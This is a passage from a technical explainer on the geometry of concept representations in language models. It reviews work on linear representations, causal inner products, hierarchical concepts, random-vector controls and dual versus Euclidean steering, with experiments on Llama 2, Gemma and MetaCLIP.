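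A model with d = 2 can't do this, because the context vectors for A and B are not multiples of each other and so already span both dimensions. Once the model gets A and B right, the two differences must be equal, and it can't produce C. In this example, a small d extends a pattern from some contexts to all of them, but the softmax formula doesn't guarantee that the pattern holds in those first contexts. Whether real text is more like A and B or more like C is an empirical question.

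### Concepts without word pairs

The subspace test needs a list of pairs, and many concepts don't have one. Lee and colleagues give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for it in an inner layer of their Claude 3 Sonnet model, and strengthening that direction made the model write about the bridge. The subspace test doesn't apply here because no two words differ only in whether they are the Golden Gate Bridge, but one can still measure and steer along the direction. Lee and colleagues note that a later paper by Park and others extends the theory to categories such as "mammal" and "animal" and relies less on pairs.

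Even when a concept has word pairs, the model may not have a single token for each word. Llama 2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no token vector for the whole word. Some tokens also have more than one use, such as "est", which is French for "east" but also starts "estuary". Park and colleagues could discard the split words but not the ambiguous tokens, which they say made their results noisy. After filtering, they had 63 pairs for singular and plural, but only 5 for adjectives with "un-" and 4 for pronouns and their possessives, which are small samples for establishing a common direction.

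A common direction was found for every one of the 27 concepts except the relation between a thing and its part, as in (bus, seats). The relation between a country and its capital passed the test, even though Vienna is not Austria with one property changed. So the fact that a seat is not a bus with one property changed is not enough to show that the relation between thing and part was never a proper concept.

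### Parallel differences without a concept

Marconato and colleagues point out that the differences between strings such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could be parallel too. The lemma would hold for them as it does for king and queen, because it only involves probabilities. In the extreme case where only one dimension affects the predictions, all the differences that affect them are parallel.

Parallel differences alone don't show that a model represents a concept that people would recognise. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with pairs that people have listed and then testing the model on them. Searching for parallel differences first and naming the concept afterwards gives much weaker evidence. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens contains about 512 million pairs, and someone who searches them can probably invent a concept to fit whatever they find.

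### Concepts with more than two values

Language is a concept with many values, and Park and colleagues treat it as a set of two-valued concepts, such as French to German and French to Spanish. Language can still be represented linearly. For any one word, the step from English to German equals the step from English to French plus the step from French to German, so the steps between three languages span at most a plane, and the steps between k languages span at most k − 1 dimensions.

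Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and whether this counts as linear depends on the feature. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the direction from one day to the next turns by about 51 degrees at each step, so "the day after" has no single direction. But a linear probe can easily detect whether the day is Monday, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six.

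### Why the weak hypothesis is hard to refute

The main difficulty with the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says only that some features are directions, is that counterexamples don't refute it. If someone offers weekdays as a counterexample, a defender can reply that weekdays were not among the "some". One good example is enough to make the weak form true, so it is unclear why it should be called a hypothesis. Lee and colleagues take the distinction between the weak and strong forms from a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith.

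Further examples don't establish a general law either. Finding a direction for gender doesn't show that tense has one, and even "gender" can mean different things. Park and colleagues tested whether masculine nouns turn into feminine ones, while the Anthropic researchers looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. A result for one model also may not hold for a successor with different training data or a different design.

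Whether a concept appears to be linearly represented can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg with a model trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's.

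Some researchers use statistical tests instead. For example, they check whether a model's vectors line up with attributes such as age and occupation better than they do after random shuffling. Lee and colleagues object that such a test can only reject a particular assumption about how vectors without linear structure would look, which doesn't establish that the structure is linear.

### A statement that can fail

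Lee and colleagues propose that researchers limit each claim to one model, one place inside it, one feature and one distribution of inputs. Researchers should also specify whether the claim is about how the representation forms or how the model uses it.

For a claim about formation, let r(x) be the model's vector for input x at the chosen place and let y(x) be the true value of the feature. The model represents the feature linearly if, for some matrix W and vector b, W r(x) + b predicts y(x) with an average error of at most ε, a tolerance the researcher sets. For example, a researcher might claim that a linear function of Llama 2's context vectors distinguishes French from Spanish Wikipedia passages with at most 5% error. This claim is false if the best linear function is wrong 20% of the time, however well linear functions predict other features. For a claim about use, the researcher also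 specifies an intervention on r(x) and checks whether the output changes as it should.

This is a clear improvement, but such a claim can still be too easy to satisfy. Almost any concept passes if the tolerance is loose enough. Too few inputs also make it easy to pass, because a linear function with a constant term can fit any labels on up to d + 1 points in general position, where d is the dimension of the representation. For d = 4,096 that is 4,097 texts, so the error has to be measured on texts not used to fit the probe.

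The condition for formation is also weaker than the subspace test. If the chosen place is the table of token vectors, gender meets the condition even in the earlier arrangement where the two differences are at right angles.

Some features are linearly represented at the output layer by design. For instance, the model's log-odds of "queen" against "king" are a linear function of the context vector. A claim that a feature is linearly represented at the last layer is therefore informative only if the feature is defined independently of the model's output, such as the language the author wrote in.

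## Angles, orthogonality and the choice of inner product

A model's probabilities determine whether two token differences are parallel, but not the angle between two differences that aren't parallel.

Suppose one concept has the token difference (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). These are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. We multiply every token vector by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and change the context vectors so that every prediction stays the same.

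| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First token difference | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second token difference | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A context vector | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Log-odds for the first pair | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds for the second pair | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine between the differences | 0 | 0.71 |

If we replace the 1 in the top right corner of the matrix with 10, the cosine becomes 0.995, and with −10 it becomes −0.995. With the right matrix, two differences that aren't parallel can have any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

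Exactly parallel differences stay parallel under all these changes of coordinates, but measured differences are only roughly parallel, and their cosine depends on the coordinates. If queen − king and woman − man have a cosine of 0.9, some change of coordinates reduces it to 0 without changing any prediction. So even the usual test for a shared direction depends on the choice of inner product, which defines lengths and angles.

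### Why no conversion works in all coordinates

The same problem arises in turning a probe into a steering vector. A general method for this should give matching answers in every coordinate system, but Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only method that does so always returns the zero vector.

In two dimensions, suppose the recipe turns the probe (1, 0), which reads off the first coordinate, into the steering vector (p, q). Doubling the second coordinate of every representation doesn't change this probe, so the recipe must still return (p, q). But in the new coordinates the old steering vector is (p, 2q), so q must be 0. Adding the first coordinate to the second doesn't change the probe either, but it turns (p, 0) into (p, p), so p must also be 0.

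An inner product makes the conversion possible, at a price. The converted vector is then consistent only under rotations, reflections and shifts, which preserve all distances. If we keep only its direction and ignore its length, it is also consistent under uniform scaling. Yao and colleagues sort many common measurements by the largest family of coordinate changes that leaves them alone:

| Coordinate changes | Examples of what survives |
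|---|---|
| All invertible linear maps and shifts | Rank, span, whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | Cosines between directions, orthogonality, nearest neighbours, leading principal components |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts only | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering intervention |

The output layer allows every change in the first row, so its predictions alone can't support a claim about anything in the other two.

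Researchers often overlook this. Yao and colleagues give the example of a 2024 paper in which Bhalla and others use probe weights as steering vectors and compare the two kinds of vector by cosine.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's angles are facts about that model, because the model comes with one particular set of coordinates. But they say such an angle is a property of the weights together with the training procedure, so a researcher should show that the angle recurs across training runs before claiming anything more general.

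### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product by requiring the token directions of any two causally separable concepts, such as gender and language, to be orthogonal. They call an inner product that meets this requirement a causal inner product.

Any inner product of vectors a and b can be written as a·Mb, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. For the ordinary dot product, M is the identity matrix. Suppose M makes the token directions of separable concepts orthogonal, and let w be the token direction for gender. Then Mw is the steering vector for gender. Its dot product with w is positive, and its dot product with the token direction of every concept separable from gender is zero, as a steering vector requires.

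In the earlier example, the token directions were (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. They are orthogonal under the inner product defined by the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying by this matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), the steering vector we found before, and (1, 1) into (0, 1), which changes the language without changing the gender.

In a real model, known concepts provide too few constraints to determine M directly. With d = 4,096, M has about 8.4 million free entries, and 27 concepts provide at most 351 pairs to constrain them. Park and colleagues therefore assume that the steering vectors for two separable concepts give uncorrelated scores across the vocabulary. The intuition is that knowing whether a randomly drawn token is French should tell us almost nothing about whether it is male or female.

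If Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, this assumption makes M = Σ⁻¹ a causal inner product. The covariance between the scores for concepts w and u is then (Mw)·Σ(Mu) = w·Mu, so two concept directions are orthogonal under this inner product when their scores are uncorrelated. The requirement still leaves d free parameters in M. Park and colleagues have no principle for fixing them and use Σ⁻¹ because it is simple.

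The four tokens in the example are king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). Their inverse covariance matrix has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). This is four times the matrix above, so the estimate gives the right steering vectors. It does so because the list contains every combination of gender and language exactly once. If we remove "reine", the estimated steering vector for gender points along (2, −1), so it also raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king", by half as much as those of "queen" against "king".

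The estimate also makes the cosine the same in all coordinates. If we multiply every token vector by A, the covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the two changes cancel in a·Σ⁻¹b. The cosine still depends on which tokens are in the vocabulary and on giving them equal weight. This invariance doesn't contradict the theorem of Yao and colleagues, because the conversion now uses the whole vocabulary as well as the probe.

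Researchers often do this by whitening. They subtract the average token vector from each token vector and multiply the result by Σ^(−1/2), so that the token vectors vary equally in all directions. They multiply the context vectors by Σ^(1/2), which keeps the predictions unchanged. The ordinary dot product between whitened token directions then equals the causal inner product, and a concept's token direction and its steering vector point the same way.

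### Tests on Llama 2

Park and colleagues' 2023 tests on Llama 2 used 641 word pairs for the 27 concepts. For each pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs for the same concept and measured how closely the left-out pair's difference aligned with that average. As a baseline, they did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. The left-out pairs were clearly better aligned than the random ones for every concept except the thing-part concept, which had 13 pairs.

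Leaving out one pair at a time prevents a pair from being compared with itself, but pairs can still share a word. Two differences such as black − ant and black − crow have a cosine of about 0.5 even if all the token vectors are random, because both contain "black". This may explain part of the result for things and their colours, but it can't explain the result for verbs and their past tenses, where the words generally differ from pair to pair.

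Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but related concepts, such as different verb endings, were not. The direction from English to French overlapped with the directions from French to German and French to Spanish, but hardly at all with the direction from German to Spanish, which doesn't involve French.

Park and colleagues were surprised to find that the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in Llama 2, though it did worse than the causal inner product on some. For example, the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary dot product reflected meaning poorly, but the causal inner product still reflected it well. Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma may differ because it uses the same embedding table for input and output.

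The token directions also worked as probes. The direction from French to Spanish, computed from word pairs alone, separated 218 French contexts from 214 Spanish ones, and the gender direction did not. This test avoids the problem with angles because applying a token direction to a context vector doesn't require choosing an inner product.

The steering experiment used 15 prompts for which the model's top prediction was "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the vector Σ⁻¹w for gender increased the odds of "queen" relative to "king" and left the odds of "King" relative to "king" almost unchanged. By the log-odds identity, the shift is the same for every prompt, so the extra prompts add no evidence about it, but they do show which word becomes most likely. After "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of the vector made "queen" the most likely word and removed "king" from the top five.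 After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word became "woman".

### Categories as corners, hierarchies as right angles

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to concepts without word pairs, such as "animal". It requires that adding the vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of any two animal words, or of any two non-animal words.

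Every animal word therefore has the same dot product with the animal vector. If "dog" had a higher dot product than "cat", adding the vector would also raise the probability of "dog" relative to "cat". All non-animal words must also have the same dot product with it, which we can set to zero by moving the origin of the token vectors without changing the predictions. The difference between the two dot products gives the animal vector a natural length, whereas earlier concepts had only a direction.

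Once the vectors have lengths, a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} becomes a shape with one corner for each member, which Park and colleagues call a polytope. If the model can set the members' probabilities freely, the shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and so on.

A hierarchy of concepts produces right angles between vectors in whitened coordinates. Making a text more about animals shouldn't change whether the animal is a mammal, so the animal vector must be orthogonal to mammal − animal. The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus an orthogonal vector. The bird vector has the same form, so the mammal and bird vectors share a component and should have a clearly positive cosine. The difference animal − plant should likewise be orthogonal to bird − mammal.

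To test this, Park and colleagues took more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies. They used nouns and verbs for Gemma 2B and only nouns for Llama 3 8B. For each concept, they fitted a vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the remaining 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for others, and the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. The cosines between the parent vector and the child − parent difference were also close to 0, as predicted, though for Gemma this did not hold without whitening.

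In the steering experiments, adding the vector for the change from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average. The average change for reptile words against mammal words was only −0.06, but its standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often changed by a factor of 3 or more. The vectors had also been fitted to all the words, including the ones used to measure the effect.

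### The objection from random vectors

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both the right angles and the polytopes appear by default. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly orthogonal. If both vectors have length 1 and we rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. That is 0.016 for Llama 2, with d = 4,096, and 0.022 for Gemma 2B, with d = 2,048. On this view, a cosine of about 0.02 between two concepts is no evidence of what the model has learned.

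Whitening strengthens the effect because it removes the directions that many token vectors share. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening and a suitable choice of origin could make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, and the predicted right angles would then hold for any hierarchy, even an arbitrary one.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, the letters a to f. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and declare that a is a special kind of blegg, a "lant". If the blegg vector is the average of its three letters, its dot product with a is 1/3 and its squared length is also 1/3. It is therefore orthogonal to lant − blegg, just as the animal vector should be orthogonal to mammal − animal. (They use the sum of the three letters instead of the average, which gives 1 − 3 = −2 and breaks this relation. Taking the average repairs the argument.)

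Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens (Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens), so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that the relations should still hold approximately, with errors of order 1/√d.

Any three points not on one line form a triangle, and any four not in one plane form a tetrahedron. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points almost certainly form a simplex, whatever they stand for, and another random point is very unlikely to fall inside it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their general definition of a polytope also covers odd categories such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

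Golechha and colleagues ran three controls with the original code:

- They replaced the animal hierarchy with emotion words. Joy and sadness looked orthogonal, although they expected opposites to point in opposite directions.
- They made up five categories, each with roughly 100 unrelated objects. These showed the same right angles and simplices as the real categories.
- They replaced the trained token vectors with random ones. Animal categories still formed polytopes, and the right angles remained.

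They add that a word pair doesn't identify a single concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards.

### Park's reply and the revised tests

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines but disputed the result for emotions. The plot of joy and sadness used the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, and nobody had estimated a vector for joy. Park estimated one using the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, about ten times the typical value for random vectors in Gemma 2B. The cosine is positive, as expected for two members of the same category, so the vectors are neither orthogonal nor opposite.

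Park also gave a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and sadness − joy. The angle is therefore not a right angle, as stated in the plot's caption, but the cosine is weak evidence of structure. For two unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between the first vector and the first minus the second would be 0.71.

The same arithmetic shows that the near-orthogonality of unrelated vectors in high dimensions doesn't fully explain the hierarchy result. If the animal and mammal vectors were unrelated and equally long, the cosine between animal and mammal − animal would be about −0.71 rather than the predicted 0, because subtracting the animal vector leaves a large component pointing away from it. In the revised version of the 2024 paper, Park and colleagues checked this by replacing each parent with a random concept, and the cosine moved far from 0.

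A better rival explanation for the right angles is that every mammal word is also on the list of animal words, as in the case of the bleggs. Randomly shuffling the token vectors among the words left the right angles between parent and child − parent intact, which supports Golechha and colleagues. An appendix to the revised paper derives this result by showing that the average of a set of random vectors is almost orthogonal to the difference between that average and the average of any subset.

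They then fitted each concept to its own random 70% of words, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. With shuffled vectors, the cosines changed from about 0 to around −0.2, roughly what we should expect of random vectors. If each concept's vector is a simple average and the parent has twice as many words as the child, the expected cosine is about −0.24, because only 70% of the words used for the child are also used for the parent. With the trained vectors, the cosines stayed close to 0.

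Shuffling is a useful control because it changes only which word has which vector, and leaves the softmax formula, the number of dimensions and the covariance matrix the same. Any effect that disappears must therefore come from what training has put into the vectors of particular words. After shuffling, held-out words also no longer score close to 1 for their category, and siblings such as mammal and bird no longer resemble each other.

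The right angles between unrelated concepts are poor evidence that a model has learned to separate those concepts, and the polytopes are no evidence of it. In reply, Park defends the polytopes mainly as a definition. The theory predicts that the words in each category will cluster at that category's corner of the polytope, which random points would not do, but Park says the words are somewhat spread out in practice.

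Orthogonality can be useful even when it arises by default. When the steering vector for gender leaves the odds of "King" against "king" almost unchanged, it is equally useful in practice whether the model learned to separate gender from capitalization or whitening and high dimensionality would have separated almost any two concepts.

### Concepts as regions

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds on the causal inner product but describes a concept by its attributes instead of a list of words. Each attribute, such as "has feathers" or "can fly", has a direction and a threshold. The words that score above the threshold lie in a half-space, on one side of a flat boundary. The concept "bird" is the region where the half-spaces for its attributes overlap, and adding "can hunt" narrows that region to birds of prey.

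Xiong proves that such regions form a lattice, a system in which any two concepts have a most general concept below them and a most specific one above them. But any table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, even one filled in at random, so the theorem would also hold for random vectors. It is more informative to test whether the vectors reproduce the right table. Xiong does this on five WordNet domains, including animals, food and events, and reports that the vectors do encode such lattices. However, GPT-4o produced the reference table, both proposing the attributes and deciding which objects have them, so any mistakes it shares with the tested models would count as successes.

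## Straight lines in logits and in probabilities

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7, whatever the context. How much its probability changes depends on the starting value. A probability of 0.5 rises to 0.73, 0.99 rises to 0.996, and 0.001 rises to 0.003. Equal steps in the logits produce unequal steps in the probabilities, so a path that is straight in the logits is generally curved in the probabilities, and vice versa.

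A single inner product can't capture this, because it gives a step the same length wherever the step starts. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) instead treats two context vectors as close if they give similar predicted probabilities.

### The divergence between two predictions

They measure similarity with the KL divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over all tokens y, weighted by their probability under p. It is zero if p and q are equal and positive otherwise. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ.

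Let f and f′ be two context vectors, and let A(f) be the logarithm of Z, which is called the log-normaliser. The softmax formula then reads

p_f(y) = exp(f·g(y) − A(f))

and the log-ratio of the two predictions for a token y is

log [p_f(y) / p_f′(y)] = A(f′) − A(f) − g(y)·(f′ − f)

Only g(y) varies between tokens, so averaging under p_f just replaces it with the mean token vector m(f), the sum of all token vectors weighted by their current probabilities:

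KL(p_f‖p_f′) = A(f′) − A(f) − m(f)·(f′ − f)

The vector m(f) is also the gradient of A. Adding a small vector v to f multiplies each term exp(f·g(y)) in Z by about 1 + v·g(y), so log Z grows by about the average of v·g(y), which is v·m(f). The KL divergence is therefore the gap at f′ between the graph of A and its tangent plane at f. For a convex function like A, this gap is called a Bregman divergence.

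How quickly the gap opens depends on how strongly A curves. The step v changes each token's probability by about p(y) times v·(g(y) − m(f)). Adding up the effects on the mean token vector gives a change of Cov(f)v, where Cov(f) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, again weighted by their current probabilities. This matrix is the Hessian of A, its table of second derivatives, and for small steps

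KL(p_f‖p_f+v) ≈ ½ v·Cov(f)v

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, note that the right side is half the variance of the logit changes under the current prediction. This variance is zero for a step that raises every logit by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the approximation with 99 small interventions at inner layers of 11 models, carrying the covariance back through the later layers. The actual divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one, with a median of 1.00.

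Cov(f) depends on the predicted probabilities, unlike the covariance matrix used to define the causal inner product. Raising a single token's logit by the same small amount produces about 16 times as much KL divergence from the original distribution when the token's probability is 0.8 as when it is 0.01.

### Two midpoints between Paris and Berlin

Suppose the vocabulary is "Paris", "Berlin" and "the", with token vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). One context gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19, and another gives 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19. The two context vectors are then about (1.44, −2.94) and (−2.94, 1.44). The mean token vectors are (0.80, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.80), whose coordinates are the probabilities of "Paris" and "Berlin".

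There are now two ways to go halfway from one context to the other.

| | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Second context | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Midpoint of the context vectors | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Midpoint of the distributions | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.19 |

Averaging the context vectors takes the geometric mean of each token's two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. The geometric mean is 0.09 for each city and 0.19 for "the", so "the" becomes the most likely token. The midpoint of the distributions also has a context vector, (0.76, 0.76), which is far from the midpoint of the original context vectors, (−0.75, −0.75).

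Park and colleagues call the first path primal interpolation and the second dual interpolation. The primal path is straight in the coordinates given by the context vectors, and the dual path is straight in those given by the mean token vectors. *An elementary introduction to information geometry* (Nielsen, 2018) calls spaces with two such coordinate systems dually flat.

Both midpoints minimise an average KL divergence between the prediction and the two endpoints, but with the arguments in opposite orders. The midpoint of the context vectors gives the prediction q with the smallest average KL(q‖p) over the endpoints p. This divergence is large if q assigns high probability to a token that has low probability under p, so q assigns low probability to both cities. The midpoint of the mean token vectors minimises the average KL(p‖q), which is large if q assigns low probability to a token that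 has high probability under p, so q keeps substantial probability on both cities.

Park and colleagues compare interpolating between context vectors to AND, and dual interpolation to OR. They tested both on MetaCLIP-2, an image–text model, with the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog". Halfway between the two context vectors, a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more likely than at either end. Dual interpolation spread the probability over pictures that suited either caption. The AND comparison fits the dog example but can mislead for text. With the Paris and Berlin contexts, "the" becomes the most likely word only because neither context gives it a very low probability, not because it combines anything about the two cities.

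### When the average is not a mixture

Park and colleagues say that dual interpolation corresponds to a linear mixture of the two distributions. This holds exactly in the example, where d is one less than the number of tokens and the model can produce any mixture. With fewer dimensions, many distributions can share the same mean token vector, and the model can produce only one of them.

For instance, if the four tokens are at the corners of a square, splitting the probability evenly between two opposite corners gives the same mean as splitting it evenly among all four. Of these two distributions, the model can produce only the second.

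Matching the mean still gives the closest prediction to the mixture that the model can make. The earlier result on the lowest reachable cross-entropy implies this, and *Fast approximations of the Jeffreys divergence between univariate Gaussian mixture models* (2021) proves it for a wider class of models. The prediction equals the mixture only if the model can represent the mixture.

Parallel differences can make a mixture impossible to represent. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give GPT-2 a sentence in which a jester debates whether to bow to the king or the woman first. Ideally, "king" and "woman" would each get a probability of about 0.4 as the jester's choice, but GPT-2 gives "woman" 0.5, "queen" 0.2 and "man" 0.1. If queen − king exactly equalled woman − man, the product of the probabilities of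 "king" and "woman" would have to equal that of "queen" and "man". In the ideal prediction, the first product is 0.16, but the second is at most 0.01 because "queen" and "man" have only the remaining 0.2 to share.

### Adding a probe to a context vector

Suppose a linear probe β predicts a concept from the context vector f, with log-odds β·f + b for some constant b. The usual way to steer with the probe is to add a multiple of β to f, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering. But β is a dual vector, meaning a linear function from context vectors to numbers, so this adds two different kinds of object.

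The mean token vector is an average of token vectors, so we can add β to it without mixing the two spaces. In dual steering, we look for a context vector whose mean token vector is m(f) + tβ, where t sets the strength. The resulting predictions are the same in every coordinate system, because β and the token vectors change in the same way.

In the Paris–Berlin example, the probe for "Berlin" against "Paris" is (−1, 1). From the first context, Euclidean steering follows the straight line between the two context vectors, so the probability of "the" rises to 0.52 on the way. Dual steering moves probability directly from "Paris" to "Berlin" and leaves "the" at 0.19.

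### What the theorem assumes

The theorem on dual steering concerns changing a context vector f₀ to a vector f that gives the probe a chosen value, β·f = c. Among the vectors with that value, the closest to f₀ is the one whose prediction has the smallest KL(p_f₀‖p_f). If such a closest vector exists, its mean token vector is m(f₀) + tβ for some t.

The proof uses the gradient of this divergence with respect to f, which is m(f) − m(f₀). At the closest point, no step that keeps β·f fixed can reduce the divergence, so the gradient is orthogonal to every direction orthogonal to β and is therefore a multiple of β. This holds for any vector β, whether or not β·f measures a concept.

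Park and colleagues need two further assumptions to conclude that dual steering also minimises side effects. The probe must give the concept's exact probability at every context vector. The predictions must also be what they call concept-factorizable, meaning that the vocabulary consists of pairs such as "father" and "mother" plus neutral tokens such as "friend", and that every pair divides its probability in the same proportion.

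Under these assumptions, the KL divergence has two parts. One depends on the change in the proportion, and the other depends on the changes in the pairs' total probabilities and in the probabilities of the neutral tokens. Every candidate has the same probe value and therefore the same proportion, so the first part is the same for all of them. The candidate with the smallest total divergence therefore has the smallest side effects.

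The second assumption is very strong. If every pair has the same odds across the whole set of candidates, and the output layer has no biases, all the pairs must have exactly the same token difference. The theorem therefore assumes the parallel differences found in trained models, so it can't explain them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that factorization may fail in practice, but argue that dual steering should still behave differently from Euclidean steering.

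### Computing the path

A context vector can be anywhere, but a mean token vector can't leave the convex hull of the token vectors. In the example, dual steering can move at most 0.80 of probability from "Paris" to "Berlin". Moving more would make the probability of "Paris" negative, so no context vector corresponds to a point beyond that limit.

Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps. A step v changes the mean token vector by about Cov(f)v, so they choose v to make Cov(f)v a small multiple of β. For the first Paris–Berlin context, v points along (−1.25, 100). It raises the logit of "Berlin" much more than it lowers that of "Paris", because moving one percentage point of probability from "Paris" to "Berlin" doubles the probability of "Berlin" but reduces that of "Paris" by only an eightieth.

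This fails if the model is almost certain. If "father" and "uncle" have nearly all the probability, the covariance contains almost no variation between "father" and "mother", and no reasonable v gives the desired change. The fix is to add a small number α to the diagonal of the covariance matrix and solve

(Cov(f) + αI)v = β

where I is the identity matrix. They take a step of fixed length along v, recalculate the covariance and repeat. With Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens this would be very slow, so they use only the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step.

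The regularised method is a compromise between the two kinds of steering. It takes the dual step in directions where the variance is far above α, while v is close to β/α, which is Euclidean steering, where the variance is far below α. Park and colleagues found that the first steps made the predictions more even, and the mean token vector then moved more nearly along β. The alignment worsened again when the path approached the edge of the hull.

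The compromise also makes the step depend on the coordinates again, because αI stays the same when they change. Picozzi found that a regularised step of this kind is the same in every coordinate system if the added matrix changes with the coordinates, but quite different if the matrix is reset to the identity.

Entesari and colleagues use the covariance as a penalty instead. They search for vectors that raise a reward score when added just before the output layer, and penalise each vector according to the logit variance it causes. Across four models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, their method had the highest average best reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. They caution that the penalty approximates the KL divergence only for small interventions.

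### Tests on Gemma and MetaCLIP

Earlier experiments with the causal inner product used log-odds, such as those of "King" against "king", to evaluate steering. But both words can lose probability to a third word even if their log-odds stay constant. Park and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of steering by their effect on the whole probability distribution.

For Google's Gemma-3-4B, the concepts were three changes of verb form (to the third person, the "-ing" form and the past tense) and the change from English to French. The contexts came from ordinary web text, but only those where the three most likely tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.7 and were all on the same side of the concept's word pairs (all English, for example). The results may not hold in contexts where the concept hardly matters.

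For MetaCLIP-2, the context vectors came from captions, and images took the place of tokens. Some images showed coloured shapes and covered concepts such as blue to red. Others were photographs and covered concepts such as dog to cat. A photograph of a dog and a bicycle was paired with one of a cat and a bicycle. A photograph of a dog and a cat had no partner, so it counted as neutral.

The steering vectors came from two groups of contexts, one for each value of the concept. Park and colleagues took either the difference between the groups' average context vectors or the difference between their average mean token vectors. Both separated the groups well in held-out data. They then measured side effects in three ways as the concept's probability rose towards 1:

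- the total probability of the concept's pairs, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over pair totals and neutral tokens
- the change in the ranking of these pairs and neutral tokens, with more weight on the likelier ones

Dual steering did better on all three in the main comparisons, which covered English to French, yellow to green shapes, and carrots to broccoli. In one Gemma example, the text ended with "build and", and the aim was to turn "maintain" into "maintains". Euclidean steering temporarily gave much of the probability to "to", while dual steering moved it directly from one verb form to the other. With the caption "a photo of one cat", Euclidean steering towards "dog" temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the most likely image.

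When the steering vector was a difference of context vectors, Euclidean steering did about as well on the KL divergence for several concepts. Park and colleagues attribute this to the pairs' total probability, which stayed roughly constant in those cases. Euclidean steering minimizes the KL divergence in the other direction, where the part due to changing the concept is proportional to the pairs' new total probability. It can reduce this part by moving probability to neutral tokens, but it loses this advantage if the total doesn't change. The ranking of the other outputs could still shift considerably.

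Another, simpler reason may be that a difference between context vectors is already a displacement in context space, so adding it to a context vector doesn't mix the two spaces. The usual objection to Euclidean steering applies instead to the difference between mean token vectors.

The assumption about the probe did not hold exactly. At the same probe value, contexts reached by dual steering usually had a lower probability of the target concept than natural contexts did. The experiments support dual steering as a practical method, but they don't confirm the conditions under which the theorem guarantees the smallest side effects.

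This geometry follows from the softmax formula alone, so it isn't specific to language. The tests show that dual steering is useful in two quite different trained models for concepts that people recognise. They don't cover models without a softmax. For image–text models, the geometry also depends on the chosen collection of images. Adding or removing images changes the mean vector and the covariance, which changes the steering path even if the network stays the same.

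Park and colleagues tested only the output layer, but researchers usually steer at inner layers. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) carried the covariance back to inner layers and compared this with an otherwise identical method using the ordinary dot product. For three changes of verb form in GPT-2 Small, the dot-product method caused 1.3 times as much off-target divergence in the median case. In the early and middle layers of two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the ratios were 1.8 and 2.5, respectively. About three-quarters of the way through these two models, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

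## Whether equal predictions imply equal linear structure

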